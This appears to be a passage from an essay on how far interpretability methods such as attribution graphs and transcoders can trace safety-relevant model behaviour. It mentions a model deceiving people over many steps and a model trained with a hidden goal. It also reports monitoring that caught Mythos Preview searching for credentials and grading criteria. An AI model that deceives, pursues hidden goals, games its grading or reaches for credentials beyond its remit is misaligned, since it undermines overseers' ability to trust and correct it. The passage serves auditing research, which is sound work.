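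The behaviors that matter most for safety may also be harder than average to trace. To deceive someone over many steps, a model must keep track of what that person knows. This probably depends on attention, and attribution graphs leave out how attention patterns form. The transcoder also makes more errors on unusual inputs, such as the scrambled malware request. Venkatesh is optimistic about tracing circuits in models with shared attention vectors, but leaves open whether the pattern holds for deception or goal-directed reasoning.

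The model with the hidden goal is the best counterexample, because a handful of features had a large effect on behavior relevant to safety. However, other researchers had created the goal deliberately, using documents that described the biases in detail, and Lindsey and colleagues knew what to look for. A goal that arose by accident might not come from such documents, and might have no single feature that represents it so clearly.

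Researchers could measure this selection effect by choosing the behaviors before they know whether tracing will work. Monitoring already supplies suitable cases, such as Mythos Preview's searches for credentials and grading criteria. Anthropic could draw a random sample of flagged transcripts, try to trace the decisive token in each, and publish both the failures and the successes. If the success rate were far below a quarter, the clear circuits in the 2025 papers would be a poor guide to the behaviors that worry auditors.
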